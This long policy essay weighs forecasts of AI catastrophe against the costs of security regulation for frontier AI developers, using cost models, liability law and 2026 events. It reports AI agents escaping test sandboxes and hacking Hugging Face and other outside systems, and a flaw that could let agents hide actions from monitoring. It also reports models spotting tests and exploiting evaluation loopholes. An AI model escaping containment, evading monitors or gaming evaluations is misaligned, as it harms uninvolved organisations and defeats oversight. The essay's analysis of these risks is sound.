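Other questions mattered to only one side. If most people who had studied misalignment carefully accepted a theoretical solution to it, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk to 2 per cent, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. The sceptics cared more about whether anyone was developing technology capable of killing everybody. A question about cyberattacks barely changed either group's estimates, as one would expect if they saw hacking as harmful but very unlikely to end humanity.

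The median participant in each group would not change their risk estimate if the American government required developers to test AI systems before release. On a separate question, the median concerned participant would put the risk at 18 per cent if AI regulation passed and about 28 per cent if it did not. Participants were also considering what a law's passage would imply about the world, so neither result measures how well a law would work. For example, a government might require testing because AI had become more frightening.

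### Agreement about smaller harms

The two groups were much closer on harms short of extinction. The median sceptic put the chance of AI misuse causing a large drop in human well-being by 2100 at 4 per cent, higher than the median concerned participant's 2 per cent. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance of some very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the concerned group saw a 40 per cent chance.

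This matters for security because the groups disagreed most about AI systems acting on their own. The median concerned participant gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and a 0.5 per cent chance that people would use AI to cause it. The sceptics' medians were 0.02 and 0.03 per cent. So even among people who think extinction is fairly likely, few expect it to come from a thief or terrorist with a powerful model. Their estimates support containing models more than guarding the weights from spies, although a careless thief might also lose control of a stolen model.

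Asking about milder harms doesn't fully remove the disagreement. When the FRI asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the median concerned participant said 32 per cent and the median sceptic 1 per cent. But several sceptics thought their own figures were alarmingly high. One saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity.

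### How fast AI improves, and how soon that matters

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He says they learn mainly from text and lack the understanding of the physical world that a young child or a cat uses to plan. If he is right, the most dangerous systems would require an invention that nobody has made yet. LeCun also rejects the idea that an intelligent machine would naturally want to dominate people. He expects engineers to make AI safe much as they made jet engines safe, by improving real designs.

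Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to outperform human experts in most fields within a few years. He argues, in part, that AI already helps write the software behind its successors, so each generation could speed up the development of the next. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* describes one early example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which can propose and test changes to itself, including changes that make it better at improving itself. But the essay cautions that such results don't demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

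The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), does not choose between these views. It says progress by 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. A legislator who accepts this can't safely write a rule that works in only one of the three cases.

Forecasters have tended to underestimate the speed of AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. Bengio and colleagues list gold-medal performance on Olympiad questions among the developments since January 2025, so both predictions were too late. The experts were closer, which is a reason to trust them a little more on capabilities, but it doesn't show that their forecasts about extinction are more accurate.

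The sceptics in the FRI's later study also expected powerful AI. They gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88 per cent. The groups disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant thought AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic thought this would happen in 2450.

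Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case for a slow transition. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. A new capability has to become a reliable product, people have to adopt it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Each step takes time, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish capability from power, arguing that a very capable system can do only limited damage if people don't give it control over anything important, and that people still decide whether to give it that control.

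Sceptics in the FRI study made similar points. They expected that a "long tail" of important tasks would still need people and that robots would lag behind software. The concerned participants replied that an AI could do a great deal through computers alone, or by bribing and blackmailing people. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, argues more generally that gaining control would help a system achieve almost any goal, and that there are very few examples of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. If so, people may not get to decide how much power the system has.

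For security rules, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where harm depends on wide adoption. It is weaker for hacking and theft, because a criminal with a stolen model doesn't have to wait for hospitals or banks to reorganise, and AISI's tests suggest that models can already carry out much of a network attack.

### Whether defenders keep pace

Even fast progress might be safe if defences improved as quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning defences that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as better email filters against AI-written scams or quicker repair of software flaws. They argue that restricting access to models is hard to enforce and concentrates power in a few companies. The sceptics in the FRI study likewise thought that AI experts underrate safeguards that are very good but imperfect. They also thought that dangers would become visible before they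 were critical.

The concerned participants thought competition would make developers careless, and doubted that anyone knew how to align a very capable system. Since then, Bengio and colleagues have reported that models increasingly distinguish between a test and real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release. This gives sceptics less reason to expect that warning signs will be noticed in time.

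Defenders have a better chance in cybersecurity than in biology, where countermeasures take longer to prepare. A single probability for "AI catastrophe" does not show this difference.

### Arguments without a precedent

No AI system has caused a catastrophe so far. Anyone who was sure that existing models had an even chance of causing one by now should now be much less confident in that theory, but someone who expected danger only from much more capable models has learned very little. The security record is particularly weak evidence of safety, because successful thefts by states often stay secret.

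In the FRI study, the sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is extremely difficult. The concerned group started from a different precedent, the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. Both precedents are real, but neither closely matches AI, which people design and can in principle choose not to build. The two groups' forecasts therefore depend largely on which precedent they chose, whereas an ordinary forecast would depend more on evidence.

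The groups also disagreed about long chains of reasoning. The sceptics said that extinction requires many things to go wrong in turn. If it required five steps, each with an even chance, the probability of all five would be about 3 per cent. The concerned group answered that survival also requires many things to go right. This is a fair reply, but it shows that the estimate depends on how a forecaster divides the scenario into steps, and that adding steps can make either outcome look unlikely.

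In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader suggested that people concerned about AI rely on theory because they predict a break with history, and so have to explain why the future will differ from the past. Another replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a bad sign. The second commenter is right that the difficulty of making a case doesn't excuse its weaknesses. But the argument for guarding model weights needs far fewer steps than the argument that AI will cause extinction. Someone has to steal a dangerous model and use it, and both steps resemble things that criminals and states already do.

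### Different evidence or different assumptions

Eight weeks of sharing evidence hardly brought the sceptics and the concerned group closer together, which suggests that they did not disagree mainly because they had seen different evidence. Each group could also summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation either. Each group found changes of mind among people like themselves most informative. The concerned group would update if prominent alignment researchers did. The sceptics would update if superforecasters did, and the median sceptic would not update at all if the alignment researchers changed their minds.

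This is fairly strong support for the view that starting assumptions matter more, but the study has limits. The FRI picked people because they disagreed, and the sceptics had already kept their opinion through one long tournament. A legislator with no settled view might respond differently to the same material. The study had only 22 participants, who considered the cruxes one at a time. Nobody asked what they would think if several surprising things happened together, as they arguably did in 2026. A version of the study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), but the forecasts date from the spring of 2023.

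The two explanations also overlap, because people's assumptions determine what they count as evidence. Most sceptics wanted demonstrations and gave little weight to theory, while the concerned group was willing to act on theory before any demonstration. More debate of the same kind is therefore unlikely to help much. Real events seem more promising, since news about policy shifted the views of some concerned participants when their opponents' arguments did not.

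Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Waiting makes sense to the sceptics because they expect the evidence they want to arrive before the worst harm, but the concerned group doubts that it would.

### Who has an interest in each view

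Amodei and Hubinger work for Anthropic, which sells frontier AI. Warnings about powerful models can advertise them, and strict rules might burden smaller rivals more than Anthropic. But the warnings could also bring regulation that costs Anthropic money. LeCun spent years leading AI research at Meta, which published its models' weights and would have suffered under tight controls. He now runs a company developing an alternative to language models, and he gains if investors believe language models are a dead end.

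Academics and non-profit researchers have interests as well. Narayanan and Kapoor have built a public reputation on criticising exaggerated claims about AI. Bengio founded LawZero, an AI safety non-profit whose funding depends on people taking the danger seriously. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. He has less of an obvious commercial reason to exaggerate them, but he too has a public position to defend.

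The studies' funding and choice of participants could have biased their results. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that pays for a lot of AI safety research, funded the FRI's paired study, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded Saeri and colleagues and reviewed their design, though they say the bank did not influence the results. Many of the experts they surveyed are also co-authors, and people who study AI risks for a living may be more worried about them than other researchers. The experts answered anonymously, so they had less reason to please an employer.

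Contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* come from both sides. Bengio chaired it, Kapoor was one of the writers, and Hinton and Narayanan were senior advisers. Reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI commented on it. It makes no specific policy recommendations, which probably made it easier for such a group to work together.

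## Whether companies would protect their systems without a rule

However likely a catastrophe is, a security rule can only remove danger that companies would otherwise leave in place. Companies already spend money on security for their own reasons, and how much they spend depends largely on who would bear the loss if their security failed.

### What companies stand to lose

Mitch and colleagues set out the case that AI companies would protect their systems without a rule, then give their reasons for doubting it. A company that lets a rival copy its model weights has in effect paid for the rival's product. They add that many frontier developers have the money and technical expertise to protect themselves without the government's help, and that several have publicly promised stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. Reputation should matter too, since a bank might hesitate to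 send confidential data to a developer whose own data had just been stolen.

Some attacks can even push companies to spend too much on security. A spy who wants a frontier model, and doesn't mind whose, will probably try the developer with the weakest defences. Each developer therefore has a reason to be better protected than its rivals, although part of what it spends only moves the attack to another developer.

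But a developer whose weights are copied can still sell access to the model. A foreign intelligence service that wanted the model for hacking would have little reason to compete for the developer's customers. It would also keep the theft secret, so the developer's reputation might not suffer for years. The commercial value of a stolen model also falls quickly if open models are only about four months behind the frontier, as Epoch AI estimated. The thieves the public has most reason to fear may therefore cost the developer fairly little.

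The rest of the loss is an external cost, meaning it falls on people other than the company that could have prevented it. How much of the loss is private and how much is external depends on the danger.

| Danger | What the developer loses | What others lose |
|---|---|---|
| Theft by a commercial rival | Customers and its technical lead | Fairly little, unless the rival is careless |
| Theft by a state or criminals | Perhaps little while the theft stays secret | Damage from attacks with the stolen model |
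| Tampering | Customers' trust, if anyone discovers it | Damage to organisations that rely on the model |
| Misuse by a customer | Reputation, though refusing customers also costs revenue | Harm to the customer's victims |
| A model exceeding its authority | Repairs, investigations and delays | Break-ins at other organisations |

### How much security a company would buy

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published a simple model of this decision in 2002. A company has a probability v of suffering a breach if it spends nothing extra on security, and a breach would cost it L. Spending z lowers the probability to S(z). The benefit is the fall in probability multiplied by the loss, so the company chooses z to maximise:

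(v − S(z))L − z

One version of S that Gordon and Loeb used is:

S(z) = v/(az + 1)

Here a measures how effective the spending is. Each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. The company should stop when the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar:

vaL/(az + 1)² = 1, so az + 1 = √(vaL)

The remaining chance of a breach is v/√(vaL), so a company that stands to lose four times as much will halve its chance of a breach. If vaL is 1 or less, the company spends nothing on security.

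Suppose v is 0.2 and a is 0.1 per $1 million, so the first $10 million of spending halves the risk. If a breach would cost the company $5 billion, vaL is 0.2 × 0.1 × 5,000, or 100. Its square root is 10, so the company spends $90 million and has a 2 per cent chance of a breach.

Now suppose the breach would also cost everyone else $500 billion. Counting the whole $505 billion raises the best level of spending to about $995 million and lowers the chance of a breach to about 0.2 per cent. The extra $905 million would save society about $9.1 billion in expected losses, but only about $90 million of that would go to the company. A company that cared only about profit would not spend the extra money even if it understood the danger perfectly, so giving it better information would not be enough.

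In 2015 Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended the model to external costs in this way. They found that, for the kinds of breach function they studied, a company that takes external costs into account should raise its security spending by no more than about 37 per cent of the expected external loss. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the American president, warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that external costs may lead rational companies to underinvest in cybersecurity.

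The numbers in the example are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that every breach does $500 billion of damage to others. If only one breach in a hundred did that much damage, the expected external cost would be $5 billion per breach. The best level of spending would then be about $131 million, which is not far from what the company would choose anyway, and the chance of a breach would be 1.4 per cent. Someone who thinks a stolen model would rarely lead to disaster could therefore accept the argument about external costs and still see little need for a rule.

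The smooth curve is also doubtful for the most capable attackers. Some of the technology that SL5 requires doesn't exist yet, so the first few hundred million dollars of spending might do very little to stop a determined state.

### Competition between laboratories

Security takes time as well as money. Suppose that, because of the race, every dollar a company spends on security also costs it $3 in lost sales and research progress. The danger is the same as before, but the company now stops spending when its last dollar of security saves $4, so az + 1 falls from 10 to 5. It spends $40 million instead of $90 million, and its chance of a breach doubles to 4 per cent.

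Mitch and colleagues argue that this pressure may lead laboratories to cut corners, especially if they believe their peers aren't investing in security either. They cite former employees who said safety and security were lax because of a desire not to slow progress towards more powerful systems. People who have left a company may be unusually critical of it, but current employees are usually less free to complain.

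The remedy depends on what each company would do if it could trust the others to be careful. If it would be careful too, public promises and reliable inspection might be enough. But if it would gain by neglecting security while its rivals were careful, it would have a reason to break its promise, and a penalty would probably be needed to stop it.

Dario Amodei's proposal of September 2026 fits the more hopeful version. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his request that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any commitments about the pace of development, and says Anthropic would take it without waiting for the others.

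Anthropic had moved in the other direction in February, when it revised its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A pause does the most harm to a company whose rivals carry on, so a pledge to pause alone is hard to keep when competition is close. The revision shows that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise before the situation it was meant for arises, though it doesn't show that Anthropic's security got worse.

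*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several other companies have policies that measure the risk of their models relative to competitors' models. This is reasonable up to a point, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. But the study warns that this could lower standards across the industry, because one company's careless release would give every other company an excuse to do the same.

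### Liability and insurance

Courts could in principle correct the problem by making companies pay for the harm they do to others. A company that expected to pay the full $505 billion in the example would choose to spend $995 million on security without anyone prescribing which measures to take.

American negligence law already gives companies some reason to protect their systems. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary AI standards carry some legal force because courts ask whether a company behaved reasonably, and following common practice is not always enough. In a 1932 case, a tugboat owner breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, even though such boats commonly had none, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not excuse weak security by showing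 that its rivals' was just as weak. Nuclear operators are liable for harm done by third parties if inadequate security made it possible, and Kierans and colleagues think AI companies should be similarly responsible when others misuse their systems.

However, a company can't pay more than it has. If the company in the example could pay at most $50 billion in damages, it would act as if a breach would cost $55 billion. It would spend about $322 million and accept a 0.6 per cent chance of a breach, three times the best level for society. The larger the catastrophe, the smaller the share of the damage the company could be made to pay for.

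Congress faced this problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry, so that victims can get money quickly. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap does not limit the damage from an accident, but they still see it as a useful model because a government could offer a similar cap to AI companies that adopted rigorous safety standards.

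Proof is another obstacle, at least in cases of theft. Victims of an attack would have to show that the attacker used a particular model and that its developer had failed to protect it, perhaps years after a theft that nobody noticed.

Even perfect liability might encourage the wrong kind of security. Lam (2015), in *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity*, modelled a software vendor and customers who can both take precautions. When the vendor was liable for all damage, it spent too little on deterring attacks and too much on limiting the damage afterwards. Partial liability combined with a minimum security standard could produce the efficient result. This supports a rule, but the argument may not fully apply to catastrophic harm, because software customers can protect themselves in ways that the victims of a biological attack mostly can't.

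California is testing what the courts can do. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, and says the attack was one of "80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that every major lab had identified the same problem and that the suit appeared to single the company out.

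Bonta seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Bonk's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, though a court might count violations differently. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, which is a more serious threat than the penalties.

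Insurance could help if insurers inspected companies' defences and charged careless companies more. Kierans and colleagues cite research on the nuclear industry in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that well-documented governance can reduce an operator's liability and improve its access to insurance. But insurers normally set prices from past losses, and no AI catastrophe has happened. A single stolen model could also harm thousands of policyholders at once, which makes the risk hard to pool. An insurer that didn't check its customers' defences could make security worse, because an insured company has less to lose from a breach. A company also has little reason to buy cover for claims so large that it could never pay them itself.

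The table shows how the company's choice changes with what it has to take into account.

| What the company takes into account | Security spending | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Its own $5 billion loss, with delay adding $3 to each dollar of security | $40 million | 4% |
| Its own $5 billion loss | $90 million | 2% |
| Its own loss and damages of up to $50 billion | $322 million | 0.6% |
| Its own loss and the full $500 billion external loss | $995 million | 0.2% |

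### What companies have promised

If market incentives were enough, the leading companies would probably make fairly firm and similar commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the published policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria, drawn partly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

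These marks are less damning than they look, because they compare AI companies with industries that have had decades to develop their methods. The graders, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. They also assessed documents, so a company with good security but a vague policy would score badly. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so most companies could promise much more without inventing anything new.

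The policies are weakest where they would bind a company when safety and profit conflict. Most use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who makes the final decision. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. Some companies had also weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why. These findings date from before Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

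Companies base their security policies on different standards. Mitch and colleagues cite a review of three companies' policies that found references to federal cybersecurity controls, an accounting body's audit standard, an international standard for managing AI and RAND's work on model weights, among others. Companies' security practices also vary widely, as FAR.AI's tests of customer safeguards showed.

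### What happened in 2026

The strongest evidence comes from failures that became public. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had escaped from an isolated testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. By late October, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Agents from other laboratories also reached real outside systems.

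Much of the cost fell on organisations that had no say in how the laboratories ran their tests, as one would expect from the argument about external costs. But a legislator can infer much less from the incidents about theft of the weights, where a company has more of its own property to protect.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after a research model had taken advantage of a faulty setting to reach the internet in a limited way. It tightened security, blocked internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before it resumed training on 1 October. They also found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, whose developers then released corrected versions. Some companies also delayed the release of new models.

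The pause was a sacrifice, because pausing gives competitors time to catch up. But it lasted no more than a month, and it came after a second failure, about two months after OpenAI disclosed the first. Outsiders also have to rely on OpenAI's word for much of the repair work. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several more weaknesses in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to the Straits Times, OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

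### Giving outsiders access

Independent evaluators could make such claims easier to check. On 15 October Anthropic said it had begun giving employee-like access to a METR team, which would publish its risk assessments. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some relevant information is too sensitive to publish, so the company wants outsiders to examine it and report their conclusions. Evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company.

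Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees will have this access, which excludes user data, legal material and information about model architecture. Anthropic can't forbid METR to publish, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand. These terms seem fairly good for a first attempt, although the redactions could matter a great deal if the worst problem fell within one of those categories.

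OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. Depending on their task, they can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will send six people for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly describe the limits of its work, which should help readers judge how much weight to give a favourable report.

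Critics say this is much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that the company expects to deepen the arrangements.

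In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputes a claim by one of them that staff are now afraid to speak. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, but an employee who is unsure might say nothing, which would make the evaluators less useful whatever their formal access.

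A more basic weakness is that evaluators can't make a company do anything. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges says an accountant with similar ties would probably have to decline the audit. The point about authority seems right, and it weakens Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. METR's presence may still be some check, because a critical public report could embarrass a company in front of customers, employees and legislators.

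Evaluators also create a security risk, because a thief could get into a laboratory through anyone with deep access to it. In 2026, METR disclosed two of its own security incidents. In one, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, but evaluators who hold more secrets will probably attract more capable attackers.

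### Restraint after harm

The events of 2026 support two different conclusions about voluntary action. The favourable one is that companies that saw their systems cause harm stopped work, repaired their defences and invited outsiders in before any federal law required it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the new assessors partly because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything, but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge.

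The less favourable reading is that OpenAI showed restraint only after the harm was done. According to Bonta, it had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, so it can hardly have been unaware of the risk. If he is also right that it ignored or missed earlier signs of agents escaping, a warning that did little harm, and only to other people, was not enough to change its behaviour. These are allegations in a lawsuit, and OpenAI has not yet had a chance to answer them in court.

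It is also doubtful that market pressure caused this. Anthropic and OpenAI had both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that includes outside assessment, and ITPro says political pressure forced OpenAI to act. California's lawsuit can't explain the decision to bring in assessors, because OpenAI said in October that it was already finalising their contracts. But the company acted while politicians were debating new rules, and it might have done less if it had been sure none would follow.

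On balance, the second reading fits the record better for dangers whose costs fall mainly on others. The first still gives some reason for optimism about harms that start small, since companies did learn from survivable break-ins. It gives much less reason for optimism about someone using a stolen model to start an epidemic, because the first visible harm could be the catastrophe itself. The improvements may not last either. OpenAI says longer assessments will follow Apollo's four-month one, but its promises are voluntary and it could change its mind once public attention has moved on.

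## Calculating how much regulation a belief supports

After judging how much danger companies would leave in place, a legislator can use a short calculation to estimate how strong a belief in catastrophe must be to support a particular rule.

### The break-even test

A rule is worth having if:

p × r × L > C

Here p is the yearly chance of a catastrophe through a security failure, r is the share of that risk the rule removes, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is the yearly cost of the rule. Rearranging gives the break-even probability, the value of p above which the expected benefit exceeds the cost:

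p = C/(rL)

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and Congress is considering two rules. The strict rule costs $5 billion a year and removes 20 per cent of the risk. The tiered rule, which puts heavy duties only on developers of the most dangerous models, costs $1 billion a year and removes 8 per cent. The strict rule breaks even if the annual probability of catastrophe is 5/(0.2 × 1,000), or 2.5 per cent, and the tiered rule breaks even at 1/(0.08 × 1,000), or 1.25 per cent.

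The table shows the yearly benefit minus the cost for three people with different beliefs. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Person | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Strict rule | Tiered rule | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.1% | −$4.8 billion | −$0.92 billion | Neither |
| Undecided | 1.57% | −$1.86 billion | +$0.26 billion | Tiered |
| Worried | 5% | +$5 billion | +$3 billion | Strict |

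The undecided person thinks the sceptic is 70 per cent likely to be right and the worried person 30 per cent, which gives 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 5, or 1.57 per cent. The worried person's view contributes 1.5 of those 1.57 points, because 5 per cent is fifty times 0.1 per cent. So someone can think the sceptics are probably right and still have good reason to support a rule.

Even if p is above the strict rule's break-even point, a cheaper rule may be the better choice. Moving from the tiered rule to the strict one costs another $4 billion and removes another 12 per cent of the risk, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 3.3 per cent. Somebody who put p at 3 per cent would gain from either rule, but more from the tiered one.

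The test needs a yearly probability, but most published forecasts cover longer periods. The 272 experts surveyed in late 2025 gave every AI risk at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Over about five years, that minimum is about 1 per cent a year, which is too low to support either rule in this example.

The result depends just as much on the size of the loss. If the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the break-even points rise to 25 and 12.5 per cent, and even the worried person should reject both rules. If it would cost $10 trillion, the points fall to 0.25 and 0.125 per cent, and the sceptic comes close to accepting the tiered rule. But p and L must refer to the same event, so a person who raises L to include much larger disasters should normally lower p, since those disasters are less likely.

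### Whether the rule would work

If the strict rule instead removes only 2 per cent of the risk, its break-even probability rises to 25 per cent a year. The worried person would then lose $4 billion a year by supporting it, even though their fear hasn't changed.

An r of 20 per cent is fairly demanding. Suppose half the danger comes from companies the rule covers, and the rest from foreign developers and openly released models. If 80 per cent of the covered companies comply and the required measures stop half of the failures, r is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.2. If the main attackers are foreign intelligence services and the measures stop only one failure in twenty, r falls to 0.02. Other industries' records help somewhat in estimating compliance, but less in estimating how well a measure would stop a spy.

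A high p can go together with a low r. Someone who is worried because they think the best state hackers can get into almost anything should also expect a rule to achieve less. The undecided person then can't simply average the two probabilities. If the strict rule removed 20 per cent of the risk on the sceptic's view but only 5 per cent on the worried person's, its expected benefit would be about $0.9 billion a year instead of $3.1 billion.

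A belief in catastrophe is therefore not enough to support RAND's conclusion. Mitch and colleagues ask in their introduction whether the government could implement security standards without doing more harm than good. But they leave this question out of their conditional, which goes directly from the belief to the strict rule.

The belief is not necessary either, because ordinary espionage could justify strict security. A legislator might give catastrophe no chance but see a 50 per cent chance each year that a foreign state will steal a leading model. If the theft would cost the country $80 billion in lost military and commercial advantage, the strict rule would save 0.5 × 0.2 × 80, or $8 billion a year, and cost $5 billion. Its net benefit of $3 billion would exceed the tiered rule's $2.2 billion, which comes from saving $3.2 billion at a cost of $1 billion. These numbers are illustrative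 too, and the loss would be much smaller if the thief could download a comparable open model a few months later.

### People who fear both AI and the government

Someone can expect a catastrophe, want very strong security and still oppose a government-led regime. One reason is that officials might run it badly. They could require outdated measures, or collect every laboratory's security plans in one poorly guarded office, which would be an excellent target for spies. In the test, incompetence lowers r and raises C.

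The fear of concentrated power requires another term, because a government that controls the most capable models could abuse them. Let q be the amount by which a rule raises the yearly chance of such an abuse, and M the loss it would cause. The rule is then worth having only if:

p × r × L > C + q × M

If the strict rule raised the chance of a $1 trillion abuse by half a percentage point, q × M would be $5 billion, which would cancel the worried person's entire gain from the rule.

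How much q matters depends on which powers the bill grants. An inspector who checks that a company has encrypted its weights gains little control over anyone, but an official who can shut down a model, as Ted Lieu's proposal would allow, could threaten a company that had displeased the president. So the objection is much stronger against emergency powers than against security standards.

The calculation also needs to compare regulation with the alternative. Without a rule, a few companies control the most capable models, and their executives could abuse that power too. A thief who copied the weights would have power with no legal limits. A person who worries about tyranny might reasonably decide that a narrow government standard, subject to court review, is the least dangerous of these. They might also prefer an industry-led regime, which would be consistent with their fear of AI.

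### What a rule might cost

C should include the cost of guards and software and the effects on customers, competitors and the country, but not what companies would have spent anyway. Mitch and colleagues expect a government-enforced mandate to be the most expensive of their options, because it would cover every developer of high-risk models. Their comparison describes the burden without dollar figures, so the $5 billion and $1 billion in the example are assumptions not based on any official estimate.

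The highest level of protection could cost considerably more. Sella Nevo's estimate of tens of billions of dollars for full-scale SL5 facilities is a rough starting point. If four companies each spent $30 billion on facilities that lasted ten years, the yearly cost would be $12 billion before interest and running costs. With r at 0.2, the break-even probability would be 6 per cent, so the worried person would reject the rule. They would accept it only if they believed it removed more than 24 per cent of the risk.

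Small companies would find the same requirements harder to afford. A $50 million compliance programme would take 0.1 per cent of a company's revenue if it earned $50 billion a year, and 10 per cent if it earned $500 million. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict standards could keep smaller firms out of the market and weaken competition. Exempting small companies avoids this problem, but it lowers r if any of them has a model worth stealing.

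Delay could easily cost more than equipment. If AI services were worth $60 billion a year to their users, a rule that interrupted them for one month would cost $5 billion, as much as the whole strict rule in the example. A rule that only postponed an improvement to those services would cost less.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a much more drastic intervention. A regulator caps the monthly risk that humans will lose control of AI and also limits how late each new capability may arrive, so that a foreign rival can't overtake. The laboratory divides its growing computing power among customers, research on more capable models, and safety research. In the main scenario, the danger from the final model would be about 57 times the cap without further safety research, so the laboratory has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if all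 the computing power goes to safety, so the laboratory needs at least 17.2 of the 30 months available (18 for development at full speed and 12 of permitted delay).

One policy in the model puts safety research first and then repeats the original development path, which now takes a smaller share of computing power because the total has grown. If safety research is only just productive enough for this policy to meet both guarantees, the policy lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services, including all the value from the first two years. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, another version of the policy reduces their loss to 4.1 per cent.

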